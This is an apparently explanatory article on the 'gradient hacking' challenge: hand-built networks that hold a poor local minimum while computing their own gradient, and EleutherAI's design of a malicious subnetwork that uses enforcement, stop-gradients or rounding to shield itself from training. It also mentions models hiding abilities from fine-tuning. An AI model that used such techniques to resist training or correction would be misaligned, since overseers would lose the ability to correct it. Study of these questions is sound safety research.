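The two valleys meet at a sharp peak at θ = 1, where the loss is 2. Training that starts at θ = 0.9 returns to θ = 0, and its loss falls from 1.81 to 1. Training that starts at θ = 1.1 begins with almost the same loss but goes to θ = 3, and its loss falls to 0.

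### Checking the conditions

Condition 1 holds because the loss is 0 at θ = 3 and 1 at the target.

For condition 2a, the slope is 2θ everywhere below the peak, so gradient flow gives θ(*t*) = θ₀·e^(−2*t*), which approaches 0 from every start below 1. The ball around the target can therefore have a radius of 1. The second derivative of the loss at the target is 2, so the minimum is strict. θ is the only trainable parameter, so training has nothing else to restore.

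Finite steps on the whole dataset also work. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 0.8. If each update instead uses one example chosen at random, the new value of θ is 0.8θ + 0.2*x*. This is a weighted average of θ and either 1 or −1, so once θ is between −1 and 1, it can never cross the peak. But it keeps moving around 0, at a typical distance of about a third, instead of settling there. The target would fail 2a under that training rule, which the challenge does not use.

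Condition 2b holds because G outputs 2θ on both examples, which equals the slope at every point of the ball. G is wrong above θ = 1, as the table shows, but the condition doesn't apply there. No unit whose value varies continuously with θ could match the slope on both sides of the peak, where it jumps from 2 to −2.

A designer could simplify the calculator further by scaling the output near the target so that the loss is 1 + θ²/2. The slope would then be θ, which the network already has as an input. An input might not count as an activation, since the network doesn't compute it, but the value of a hidden linear unit that copies θ with a hard-coded weight of 1 would count on any ordinary definition.

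Because G's output does not depend on *x*, the network also satisfies the first of Larsen and Kwa's variations on 2b, in which the activations equal the full gradient on every input. The other variation requires the gradient on each input separately. The correct answer is *x*, so near the target the loss on one example is (θ − *x*)² and its slope is 2θ − 2*x*. G outputs this slope if it is given a connection from *x* with a hard-coded weight of −2.

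The example also relies on hard-coding outside the calculator. At the target, P and Q are off on both examples, so all their weights would be idle if they were trainable. The weight from A to the output would also be idle, because A outputs zero there.

A new trainable connection could also remove the poor minimum. If the designer adds a direct connection from *x* to the output, with a trainable weight *b* that starts at 0, the loss near the old target becomes θ² + (*b* − 1)², so training raises *b* to 1 and the network fits both examples perfectly. The target in the worked example survives partly because the designer left such a connection out. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a similar but much more general result for a class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. A trainable linear connection from input to output removes every poor local minimum with non-negative output weights, if the network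 has at least as many units as the one it is learning to imitate.

### Why Larsen called it cheating

The network meets the challenge as Larsen and Kwa originally worded it. It therefore rules out the alternative they asked for, a proof that no gradient hacker exists under those conditions.

Larsen replied to Wentworth that the approach "feels like cheating to me", but conceded that the term "feedforward neural network" was too imprecise to exclude it. Larsen had meant a fully connected network, in which the gradient calculation has to connect to the output.

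The complaint is fair, because G is the kind of unused unit that 2b fails to exclude. Even if the designer changes its weight from 2 to −2, so that it always gives the slope the wrong sign, θ follows the same path during training. Without its calculator, the network is an ordinary example of a bad local minimum, much like the one Safran and Shamir published four years before the term "gradient hacking" appeared.

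In what EleutherAI describes as the most intuitive picture of gradient hacking, an agent inside a larger network intentionally changes the loss landscape so that ordinary training also serves the agent's objective. In Wentworth's recipe, the designer shapes the loss landscape before training begins, and the computed gradient doesn't affect that landscape.

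## The organiser's tighter rules and what they still allow

After calling Wentworth's recipe cheating, Larsen tried to exclude it by defining more precisely what counts as a neural network. In a comment under Larsen and Kwa's post, Larsen required the network to have the form

*f*(*x*, θ) = σₘ(*W*ₘ ⋯ σ₁(*W*₁[*x*, θ]))

The list [*x*, θ] holds the data and the parameters. Each *W* is a matrix of weights connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, and each σ is an activation function such as ReLU.

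### Two rules for sharing weights

The network still has more weights than parameters, so the designer supplies a weight-sharing map, ϕ, which turns the trainable parameters θ into the full set of weights. Without a restriction on ϕ, a designer could satisfy the new definition by setting the weights on the calculator's outgoing connections to zero. Larsen particularly wanted to exclude maps that always zero out the input, but admitted that a good rule was "kind of tricky" to state. The proposed rule requires that ϕ be differentiable and that each weight be able to take every value from −1 to 1 as θ varies.

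The one-parameter network built earlier from Wentworth's recipe fails this test. In Larsen's form it has 16 weights, 12 into the four hidden units and four out of them. Only three depend on θ, and the other 13 are constants, including the zero weight between the gradient calculator and the output.

Larsen also mentioned a simpler rule, under which ϕ can only duplicate parameters, so each weight is a copy of some entry of θ. Larsen called this a weaker condition, but it allows fewer maps. A copy of a parameter can take any value, so every map that only duplicates also passes the range test. The range rule still allows networks that Larsen would call cheating, while the duplication rule excludes a very large class of networks for a reason that has little to do with gradient hacking.

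### How the correct answers leak to the output

Larsen also objected that, once the calculator was connected, gradient descent could train the network to output the correct answers. The gradient depends on the residuals, which depend on those answers, so a network that computes its gradient contains some representation of them. If a trainable path leads from that representation to the output, gradient descent can strengthen it. A small change to the weights on that path is enough to start the process, so the target fails condition 2a.

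The one-parameter network shows this clearly if its calculator computes the gradient on each input separately. Near the target, θ = 0, the network outputs θ for both of its inputs, 1 and −1. The correct answer equals the input *x*, and the calculator's value is 2θ − 2*x*. Suppose the designer connects the calculator to the output through a trainable weight *c*, which starts at 0. The output becomes θ + *c*(2θ − 2*x*), and the residual is (1 + 2*c*)(θ − *x*). Averaging its square over the two examples gives

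L(θ, *c*) = (1 + 2*c*)²(1 + θ²)

At the target, the slope of the loss with respect to *c* is 4, so training lowers *c*. With a step size of 0.1, the loss falls from 1 to 0.04 after one update and to 0.0016 after two. It approaches 0 as *c* approaches −½, where the calculator's contribution cancels θ and leaves exactly *x*. The earlier direct connection from *x* to the output, which removed this minimum, is a leak of the same kind, because in this network the input is also the correct answer.

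The leak can happen even when the loss has zero slope with respect to the new connection's weight at the target. In one example, the inputs are again 1 and −1, but both have the correct answer 1, and the network outputs θ·*x*. The gradient on each input is again 2θ − 2*x*. Adding *c* times this gradient to the output gives a loss of (2*c*θ − 1)² + (θ − 2*c*)², which is 1 at θ = *c* = 0. Changing either number alone raises the loss, but raising both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.9704, and at θ = 1 and *c* = ½ it reaches 0. The target is therefore a saddle point, and someone who tested it by changing one weight at a time would mistake it for a minimum.

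But a network can compute its gradient without containing the individual answers. Condition 2b requires only that the activations average to the full gradient, which depends on the answers only through sums over the dataset. In the one-parameter network, the two answers sum to zero and the full gradient is 2θ, so a unit that computes 2θ on every input carries no information about which answer belongs to which example. Connecting that unit to the output through *c* gives a loss of 1 + θ²(1 + 2*c*)², which is at least 1 for every value of *c*.

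The target still fails 2a, because *c* has no effect on the loss when θ = 0. If a nudge moves both numbers to 0.1, training returns θ to 0 but leaves *c* at about 0.092. The same problem affects any unit that equals the full gradient on every input. The gradient is zero at the target, so the unit outputs zero there, and a trainable weight applied to that output has no effect unless the network also uses the same parameter elsewhere.

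A designer who connects the calculator through a new trainable weight therefore risks either a leak or an idle weight. The designer can avoid both by making the connection share a parameter with the rest of the network, so that training cannot change one without affecting the other.

### A general limit on what the last layer can hold

The leak follows a general pattern in networks whose output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ and so on. Suppose that training can change each output weight *vⱼ* independently, and that the units' values *hⱼ* do not depend on the output weights. The slope of the loss with respect to *vⱼ* is then

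(2/*n*) Σᵢ *rᵢ* *hⱼ*(*xᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is the residual on example *i*. At the target every slope is zero, so the residual multiplied by any last-layer unit averages to zero over the dataset. In this sense the residuals are uncorrelated with everything the last layer holds.

Now suppose that some other weighted sum of the same units, *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ and so on, gives the correct answer on every example. The residual is the output minus this sum, so it is also a weighted sum of the units, with weights *vⱼ* − *aⱼ*. Multiplying both sides of this equation by the residual and averaging over the examples gives the mean squared residual, which is the loss, on the left and a sum of terms that are all zero on the right. The loss at the target is therefore zero, which contradicts condition 1. A network of this type can meet the challenge only if no weighted sum of its last-layer units gives the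 correct answer on every example.

*Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model* (Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling, 2019) had already proved a more general version of this result. Each parameter has a list showing how fast each example's output changes as that parameter rises. At any differentiable point where the loss has zero slope, no weighted sum of these lists fits the correct answers better than the network's current outputs do. The theorem assumes that the current outputs are themselves such a weighted sum, which is always true when the last layer is linear, trainable and separate from the rest.

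In the one-parameter network, the only list at the target is (1, 1), and the correct answers are (1, −1). The best multiple of (1, 1) is zero, which leaves a loss of 1, the same as at the target. Kawaguchi and colleagues also point out that a network with enough parameters can have lists that combine to give any outputs, in which case every differentiable point with zero slope is a global minimum. The simplest way to avoid this within the theorem's assumptions is to use more examples than parameters.

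The argument does not cover some designs. If an output weight is hard-coded, or shares its parameter with another weight, it has no separate slope that must be zero. An answer held in an early layer might also never reach the last layer, for example if the ReLU units that receive it are off on every training example. If the weights into those units were free, they would be idle and the target would fail anyway. Larsen's form also allows an activation function after the last layer, which changes the slopes.

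The most interesting exception arises because the challenge requires a network to read its own weights. The last-layer units can then depend on the output weights, which the argument assumed they do not. Consider a network with a single example, whose correct answer is 2. It has one trainable parameter *v*, which is its output weight and also an input, and its last hidden unit is

*h* = 2 − *v* + 4·relu(*v* − 2)

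All the weights into the hidden units are hard-coded. For *v* below 2, the output *v*·*h* is 1 − (*v* − 1)², which peaks at 1 when *v* = 1. The loss there is 1, and training that starts anywhere below 2 returns to *v* = 1. But the loss is 0 at about *v* = 2.29, so the target, *v* = 1, is not a global minimum.

At *v* = 1 the hidden unit *h* equals 1, so doubling the output weight *v* would give the correct answer if *h* stayed the same. But the network takes a copy of *v* as input and reduces *h* as *v* rises. If the designer froze that copy at 1, *h* would stay at 1, and training would raise *v* to 2 and fit the example. Reading the weight therefore protects the target, whereas Wentworth's calculator makes no difference to training. The design is still some way from what Larsen and Kwa had in mind, because the network uses the value of a weight rather than a gradient it has computed. Its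 hard-coded weights also violate the tighter rules.

### Paths that remove bad minima

Researchers trying to make training succeed have studied related effects for years, by asking which additions to a network remove its bad local minima. *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (2018) adds an exponential unit with a direct path to the output, and a penalty that makes the unit inactive at every local minimum. In *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi (2019) proves a version that also covers regression, the type of task in the challenge, with one special unit for each output. At every local minimum of the enlarged network, the original network's parameters are a global minimum of the original problem. Kawaguchi also identifies a way this method can fail.

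Simpler additions can be enough in restricted settings. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) adds a free affine connection, a direct path from input to output with its own slope and offset. With it, any zero-slope point of the penalised loss is globally optimal if the network classifies every training example correctly with some margin. The connection helps only by making the optimal functions easier to reach, since it doesn't change which functions are optimal.

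A ReLU unit's output, relu(*z*), equals |*z*|/2 + *z*/2, so a layer of ReLU units is the sum of an absolute-value part and a linear part. For the random inputs that Zimmermann and colleagues consider, the loss is the sum of the absolute-value part's error and a squared mismatch in the linear part. Without the extra linear connection they studied, the same weights determine both terms, and training can get stuck where reducing one increases the other. A trainable linear connection can remove the mismatch whatever the other weights are.

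None of these papers rules out a gradient hacker, because the challenge doesn't require designers to include such a connection. Larsen's form has no direct path from input to output. The papers do suggest an easy way to test how robust a submission is, which is to add one of these connections with an initial weight of zero and see whether the target survives.

### Gaps in the range rule

A designer can satisfy the range rule with weights that are constant everywhere training will go. To adapt the one-parameter network, take each of its 13 hard-coded weights, with fixed value *k*, and replace it with

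- *k*, when θ is at most 10
- *k* + (θ − 10)²·sin θ, when θ is above 10

The two pieces meet with the same value and slope, so the map is differentiable. The second piece swings further and further in both directions as θ grows, so each weight takes every real value, not just those between −1 and 1. The target is at θ = 0 and the better minimum at θ = 3, both far below 10, so training from near the target follows the same path as before, and the calculator's connection to the output stays at zero throughout. If a layer may mix linear and ReLU units, which Larsen's comment doesn't forbid, the original network qualifies again.

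A designer can get around the rules even if they also require ϕ to be analytic, so that it cannot be constant on any interval without being constant everywhere. The following network has one parameter, two inputs (*x* and θ) and three linear hidden units. The dataset is one example, with input *x* = 1 and correct answer 3. To keep the table short, let *s*(θ) = 6(θ² − 1)(θ³ − 3θ − 3).

| Unit | Weight from *x* | Weight from θ | Value when *x* = 1 | Weight to the output |
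|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | θ − 3 | θ − 1 | θ² − 3 | θ |
| G | *s*(θ) − θ² | θ | *s*(θ) | θ |
| H | *s*(θ) − θ² | θ | *s*(θ) | −θ |

G and H always have the same value and opposite output weights, so they cancel, and the output is θ³ − 3θ. This has a peak at θ = −1, where the output is 2 and the loss is 1. Training moves to that point from every start below θ = 1, although the loss is 0 at about θ = 2.10. The slope of the loss is exactly *s*(θ), so G and H each compute the gradient everywhere, not just near the target.

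This network meets all the original conditions, and it satisfies the range rule because each of its nine weights is a polynomial that takes every real value. But the gradient calculation is as useless as before. The map ϕ does nearly all of the calculation and passes the result to G and H as a weight, and a second copy then erases any effect of the first. A rule that tests each weight's range separately cannot exclude this, because the problem is how the weights relate to one another. Larsen also could not require the weights to cover every combination of values, because a differentiable map from a few parameters cannot fill a space with more dimensions.

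### Why the duplication rule is too strict

Under the duplication rule, ϕ cannot calculate anything, and constants and sign changes are unavailable. With only one parameter, every weight equals θ. If the units are linear and there is one data input, a unit in the first layer has the value θ(*x* + θ), a polynomial of degree 2 in θ. Each later layer multiplies by θ again, which raises the degree by one. The loss squares the output, which doubles the degree, and taking the slope lowers it by one.

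| Layers of weights | Highest degree of any activation | Degree of the loss | Degree of its slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| *m* | *m* + 1 | 2*m* + 2 | 2*m* + 1 |

The slope always has a higher degree than any activation. Two polynomials that agree throughout an interval are the same polynomial, so no activation can average to the slope at every point near the target, and 2b fails.

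The same count works for any number of parameters. The highest-degree terms in a linear network are products of parameters, each with a positive coefficient. These terms cannot cancel, so at least one slope has degree 2*m* + 1.

The argument also extends to networks with ReLU units. Any ball around the target contains a smaller region where no ReLU unit switches on or off on any training example, so the network's outputs are polynomials there. If a signal reaches the output on at least one example, the same count rules out 2b. If no signal reaches it on any example, the output is zero throughout the region, because Larsen's form has no separate bias terms that could start a signal partway through the network. The loss is then constant in the region, and 2a fails.

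Therefore, no network of linear and ReLU units in Larsen's form, of any size or depth, can meet the challenge under the duplication rule. The forum thread contains no argument of this kind and leaves the general case unsettled. The degree count does not cover smooth activation functions such as tanh, which are not polynomials, or networks that add a bias in later layers.

This proof of impossibility is disappointing because it depends entirely on 2b requiring exact equality. The other conditions are easy to meet with duplicated weights. For example, the single-layer network θ(*x* + θ), trained on inputs 1 and 2 with correct answers 1 and 2, has a strict local minimum near θ = −2.08 with a loss of about 2.46, compared with only about 0.02 near θ = 0.70. Close to the poor minimum, the slope is nearly proportional to the distance from it, and a modest network might approximate that slope well.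 Fowler suspected that an answer would exploit the challenge's restrictions, and this proof does, although Fowler had different restrictions in mind.

### Later work on the problem

Nobody appears to have published a complete solution to the challenge, or a general proof that none exists, by early December 2026. The forum's page for Larsen and Kwa's post lists seven later posts and comments that link to it, the most recent from March 2026, and the forum's index page *Gradient hacking* lists 29 posts. No title on either list announces a result.

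The closest recent result produced with AI is by Zimmermann and colleagues, from October 2026. Generative AI helped substantially in finding the mathematics and searching for proofs, which they wrote in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But their networks do not read their own weights or compute their own gradients, and their main theorem concerns an average over normally distributed inputs rather than a fixed dataset. A further theorem extends this result to finite samples, if the samples are accurate enough.

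One of the March 2026 posts that link to the challenge, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, asks whether a model could hide dangerous abilities from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on questions with known answers. According to the post, there is no convincing empirical evidence for gradient hacking, and anyone is unlikely to prove that no setting of a large model's weights can resist fine-tuning. One commenter writes that gradient hacking is "clearly not impossible" in reinforcement learning, but that people still debate whether it can happen in ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent.

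## The all-zero network and the proposals that were never completed

Another commenter on Larsen and Kwa's post, James Payor, offered what Payor called a "troll example". It is a fully connected network with all its weights and biases at zero and no skip connections, meaning connections that bypass a layer. Payor acknowledged that ordinary training wouldn't reach this point, because people deliberately start networks away from zero, but thought it showed "a basic ingredient in controlling the gradient flow". (Payor meant how slopes pass back through the layers, not training with infinitely small steps.)

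Larsen replied that under most datasets the network fails condition 2a, because training would not return nudged weights to zero. This is correct if all the weights can change independently, and in that case the network fails 2a on every dataset. But the challenge makes some weight sharing necessary, and with shared weights an all-zero target can meet 2a.

### Why the gradient vanishes at zero

The slope for a weight is a product of factors that include the residual, the value entering the connection, and the weights on the path from there to the output. If all the weights are zero and every path from input to output passes through at least two of them, each weight's slope has another weight as a factor, so it is zero.

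A skip connection straight from input to output would break this pattern because its path has only one weight. For example, if the input and the correct answer are both 1, the loss has a slope of −2 when that weight is 0, so training immediately raises the weight.

An output bias causes the same problem. It adds directly to the output, so its gradient at zero is −2 times the average correct answer. The all-zero network therefore has zero gradient only if the correct answers average to zero. Otherwise, training moves the bias to the average answer and leaves the weights at zero. Sigmoid units can also give the output weights a nonzero gradient, because they output ½ when their input is zero, whereas ReLU and tanh units output zero.

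### Training does not return to zero

Condition 2a requires a strict local minimum, so a zero gradient is not enough. The smallest example of a network that has a zero gradient but fails the condition is *w*₁·*w*₂·*x* with a single training example, *x* = 1, whose correct answer is 1. The loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)², which is 1 when both weights are zero. The gradient is zero there, but the point is a saddle because the curvature is −2 in the direction where the weights rise together and +2 in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

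Gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1) goes to (1, 1), where the loss is 0. From (0.1, −0.1) it returns to (0, 0). But if the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ isn't exactly zero at a nearby start, it grows, so almost every nudge leads away from (0, 0). *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) proves a similar result for larger linear networks. Under its assumptions, the product of the weight matrices shrinks to zero only if every sum in a set of sums of starting coefficients is exactly zero.

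Weights that start close to the returning line can approach zero and then move away. From (0.1, −0.099), they get about ten times closer to zero in the first 1.3 units of time but end near (1, 1). Someone who stopped the simulation too early would wrongly conclude that the target at zero attracts them.

No other dataset helps. Suppose that a network of linear or ReLU units without biases has some setting with a lower loss than the all-zero setting. Multiplying all of its weights by a number *c* between 0 and 1 multiplies every output by *k* = *c*ᴸ, where *L* is the number of layers. If *A* is the average of the output times the correct answer, and *B* is the average squared output, the loss changes relative to the all-zero network by

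−2*kA* + *k*²*B*

The original setting has *k* = 1 and a lower loss than the target, so 2*A* is greater than *B*, and the change is also negative for every smaller positive *k*. Settings better than the target therefore lie arbitrarily close to it, and the target is not a local minimum. The same holds for networks with biases, because one can multiply the first layer's biases by *c*, the second layer's by *c*², and so on.

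The all-zero network therefore fails 2a whenever it meets condition 1. If all the correct answers are zero, it has the lowest possible loss and fails condition 1. In that case, the two-weight example also fails 2a, because nudging the weights to (0.1, 0) leaves both the output and the gradient at zero.

*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) proves that with squared error and data matrices of full row rank, every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global minimum. Moving the target away from zero therefore wouldn't help in an ordinary network of this type.

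### Shared weights can make zero a valid target

A network that takes its own weights as input can violate two assumptions of these arguments, that each weight is a separate parameter and that the data is the only input. One such network has a single parameter θ, two inputs (*x* and θ), one linear hidden unit and one output, and all three of its weights are copies of θ. The hidden unit's value is θ*x* + θ², and the output is θ²*x* + θ³. The only training example has *x* = −1 and correct answer 1, so the loss is (θ³ − θ² − 1)².

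| θ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.375 | 1.89 |
| 0 (target) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 1.27 |
| 0.667 | −0.148 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.466 | 1 | 0 |

Every weight is zero at the target, and training returns there from any starting value of θ below ⅔. The loss is lower at θ ≈ 1.466, so conditions 1 and 2a both hold. Training can't leave the region near zero because raising the output there would require the two weights on the path from *x* to have opposite signs, and weight sharing makes them copies of the same number. The copy of θ that the network reads contributes the θ³ term. Without that term, no setting would be better than zero.

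The network cannot meet the remaining condition, 2b, under the duplication rule, but under the original rules the designer can meet it by attaching Wentworth's disconnected calculator. Payor's idea therefore supplies another poor local minimum for that recipe.

### Deeper networks leave zero more slowly

With independent weights and more layers, the all-zero network is still a saddle, but this is easy to miss in a simulation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) restates the known result that in a linear network with one hidden layer, the curvature at zero is positive in some directions and negative in others, while with more hidden layers it is zero in every direction. The eigenvalue test for a minimum is inconclusive in the deeper networks, and the saddle becomes flatter and harder to escape as layers are added.

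The difference is large even in tiny networks. Suppose the output is a product of two or three independent weights, the input and answer are both 1, and all the weights start at the same small value. Under gradient flow, they take the following amounts of time to reach 0.9:

| Starting value of each weight | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 | 500 |

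A smaller nudge is therefore a much worse test in the deeper network. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how gradient flow leaves zero in ReLU networks without biases. The relative sizes of the weights change first, until they settle into an "escape direction". The weights then grow rapidly in that direction.

Practitioners avoid starting at this point. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two small trainable matrices to its existing weights. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which starts only one of the two matrices at zero so that the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. If both started at zero, both of their gradients would be zero and training could not begin.

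### Weight decay would hold the network at zero

Payor's example works much better under a different training rule. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, with strength λ. With three independent weights and the same single example, the loss becomes

(*w*₁*w*₂*w*₃ − 1)² + λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²)

Near zero, the product of three small weights is much smaller than their squares, so the penalty dominates. The curvature is 2λ in every direction, which makes zero a strict local minimum for any positive λ. When λ is 0.1, weights that start within about 0.17 of zero return to it. The loss at zero is 1, compared with about 0.29 when all three weights are near 0.964, so conditions 1 and 2a both hold for the penalised loss.

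Two layers are not enough, because the loss then contains −2*w*₁*w*₂, which is of the same order as the penalty. Zero therefore remains a saddle when λ is below 1 and is the global minimum at higher values. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove the general pattern for linear networks with a single output. With one hidden layer, zero is either a saddle or the global minimum. With two or more hidden layers, any amount of weight decay makes zero a local minimum that curves upward in every direction.

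Too much weight decay would violate condition 1. In the three-weight example, zero becomes the global minimum once λ exceeds about 0.397. Another local minimum remains until λ reaches about 0.472, but it is worse than the one at zero. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) establishes a similar threshold for linear networks with matrix weights, above which zero is the global minimum. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, give exact conditions that distinguish the poor local minima of these networks from global minima and saddles.

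Payor's remark that regular training wouldn't reach the all-zero network also needs a qualification. Ziyin and colleagues argue that weight decay can make the region around zero large enough to contain a standard random start. In their simulations, ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units got stuck at the zero solution when the inputs and answers were weakly related. Linear regression did better on the same tasks.

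Even if the challenge allowed weight decay, the network would still have to compute its own gradient. Near zero, each component of that gradient is approximately 2λ times the corresponding weight. A unit that reads its copy of a weight through another trainable weight near zero outputs the product of two small numbers, which is far too small. Weight decay would shrink any larger trainable weights used for the calculation, so the designer would have to hard-code the part of the network that performs it.

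### Payor's idea for a "true hacker"

Payor also suggested looking for a "true hacker" among networks that use some model of their inputs to change how their later layers work, in a way that "pushes around where the gradients go". Payor mentioned changing attention weights or saturating ReLU units. Attention weights are the proportions, computed by the network, in which an attention layer mixes information from different parts of the input. If a part's weight is near zero, very little gradient passes back to it. A saturated ReLU unit is off and passes back no gradient.

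A two-parameter network shows how this could influence training. Its output is relu(*w* − *g*·*z*), where *z* is an input that flags certain examples and *g* controls a gate. One example has *z* = 0 and correct answer 1, and the other has *z* = 1 and correct answer 3. With *g* fixed at 0, training moves *w* to 2, the average of the two answers. With *g* = 10, the unit is off for the flagged example, which therefore does not affect *w*, and training moves *w* to 1. The loss is then 4.5, although *w* = 1 and *g* = −2 would fit both examples perfectly.

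This is closer to the informal idea of gradient hacking than a disconnected calculator, because the network's response to its inputs determines which examples can change *w*. But it fails condition 2a because the gate also blocks the slope for *g*. If a nudge moves *g* from 10 to 9.9, training leaves it there. Hard-coding *g* at 10 would remove the idle parameter, but it would also remove the better setting, so condition 1 would fail.

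A more elaborate gate faces another difficulty, because a useful model of the inputs has to pass information forward while blocking slopes on the way back, and a ReLU unit that is off always outputs zero. *Programmatic backdoors*, a forum post about networks that use training to store information in their own weights, examines this problem. Sigmoid units can largely solve it, because their output is nearly constant at both ends of their range. A pair of ReLU units can form a similar step if its steepness is fixed, but in an ordinary network training can adjust the steepness of each unit separately, and the slope for one of these adjustments is not negligible. The post leaves open whether a better ReLU design exists, and notes that a network would need a great deal of control over its own activations to create even the sigmoid version.

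Payor gave no network, so there is nothing to test. A complete proposal would need a dataset, a target, specific weights for the part that models the inputs, and an explanation of how those weights would return to their values after a small change. It would also need units whose values equal the gradient, since a network can redirect gradients without calculating them. It is unclear whether the rules would allow an attention layer, because it multiplies activations together and so doesn't fit the form Larsen specified.

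### The rest of the thread

Fowler wrote "I'll have a crack" at the challenge, but posted no network in the thread. One other comment might have contained a proposal. Its author appears as "Past Account", and its text now reads only "Deleted". It still shows a score of 3 overall and −2 for agreement, so it probably made a claim that readers disputed. The text is missing from copies of Larsen and Kwa's page stored in May 2024 and September 2026.

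## Other attempts to build one by hand, and where each broke

People had tried to build a gradient hacker before 2023, under looser rules than those of Larsen and Kwa. In 2021 a group that included Evan Hubinger discussed the problem at length on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open AI research group. Leo Gao summarised the discussion in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*. The group found no working example and no proof that none exists, but it produced a fairly detailed design.

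### A malicious subnetwork inside an honest one

The design has an honest subnetwork, which performs the main training task, and a malicious subnetwork, which learns a different task. Two small functions create the malicious subnetwork's training examples by extracting a question and an answer from each of the main network's inputs. If the main task is to classify scientific papers, the first function could extract the body of each paper and the second its abstract, so the malicious subnetwork would learn to write summaries. An internal loss measures how far the malicious subnetwork's prediction is from the extracted answer. An enforcement mechanism then spoils the honest subnetwork's output by an amount that depends on this loss.

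Ordinary training should improve the summaries, because better summaries reduce the damage to the output. But this works only if training has no other way to reduce the damage. Gao expected that without protection, the internal task would drift until it became trivial, and training would disable the enforcement mechanism.

A version with a few numbers shows both problems. Let *m* be the malicious subnetwork's prediction, *a* the extracted answer and *c* the strength of the enforcement. Suppose the honest subnetwork is already right, so the output is wrong only by the penalty *c*(*m* − *a*)², and the loss is the square of that. Training starts with *m* = 0, *a* = 1 and *c* = 1. Under gradient flow, the result depends on which numbers training can change:

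| Trainable numbers | Final *m* | Final *a* | Final *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *m*, *c* | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| *m*, *c*, *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| *m*, *c* and an offset added to the honest output | 0.41 | 1 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the enforcement weakens but lasts long enough for *m* to reach its goal. If *c* starts at 0.5 instead, the enforcement fades completely and *m* stops at 0.29. In the third row, the prediction and the answer meet halfway, which is the drift Gao described. In the last row, the honest subnetwork learns to cancel the penalty, so the malicious one stops improving.

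The design also has trouble with condition 1, which requires that the target not be a global minimum. Every row of the table ends with zero loss, so every end point is a global minimum. If the malicious subnetwork could never match the extracted answer, some damage would remain, but the slope of the loss would then lower *c*, and the target would fail condition 2a. The design doesn't address condition 2b, since nothing in it computes the gradient.

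A commenter on Gao's post made a similar complaint, arguing that exhibiting gradient hacking would require a model that can model stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Gao replied that the goal was to choose weights by hand, in a reasonably ordinary architecture, that let a malicious subnetwork learn a chosen objective under SGD without the mechanism breaking down. Condition 2b is closer to the commenter's view.

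### Four ways to protect a component

Gao listed four ways to stop gradient descent from changing part of a network. The simplest is to build that part into the architecture instead of having the network learn it. An attention layer already almost provides the internal loss and the enforcement mechanism. It compares one vector, the query, with another, the key, and lets through more of a third, the value, when they match. If the query were the malicious prediction, the key the extracted answer and the value the honest output, the honest output would get through only when the prediction was good.

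Standard attention compares the prediction with the extracted answer by a dot product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. If the extracted answer is (1, 0), a perfect prediction scores 1, but the worse prediction (10, 10) scores 10. Scaling both vectors to unit length would fix this by lowering the second score to 0.71. Standard attention layers don't do this, and Gao concluded that the method wasn't reliable across architectures. The challenge's original wording allows fixed weights, but an attention layer doesn't fit Larsen's later definition of a network.

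A second method is a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. Some training setups include one. A network could also approximate one with a staircase function of many small steps, which turns 0.73 into 0.7, for example. The small steps preserve nearly all the information, and because the function is flat almost everywhere, no gradient returns. Gao doubted that a network would easily learn such a function or keep it stable during training. A stop-gradient could protect only the two functions that extract the questions and answers. It can't protect the internal loss or the enforcement mechanism, because the malicious subnetwork learns from gradients that pass through them.

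*Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggests that rounding might do the same job. The bf16 number format, common in AI training, can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2. If a program stores a weight of 1.5 in this format, rounding discards any change smaller than 1/256. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. A network might also produce very large gradients in one place, which would force the training program to scale all gradients down until those elsewhere rounded to zero. Another possibility is reinforcement learning of language models. There, the model's output turns into discrete words before it returns as input, which blocks slopes without any effort by the designer.

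None of these tricks would help with the challenge. Gradient flow uses exact slopes, so rounding has no effect. A training rule with a stop-gradient no longer follows the gradient of the loss. A staircase has a true slope of zero between its jumps, but the parameters that feed into it are then idle, which violates 2a.

The third method is to make another part of the network depend on the protected part. If the honest subnetwork uses the extracted questions and answers for its own task, changing the functions that extract them would make its answers worse, and training would reverse the change. This is the only one of Gao's methods that moves a displaced parameter back instead of leaving it where it is. But training restores the setting that suits the honest subnetwork, which might not suit the malicious one. Gao called the arrangement "pretty unstable".

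The last method is to multiply a component's output by zero. This stops gradients from reaching the component, but it also stops the component from affecting the rest of the network. Wentworth's disconnected gradient calculator relies on the same effect.

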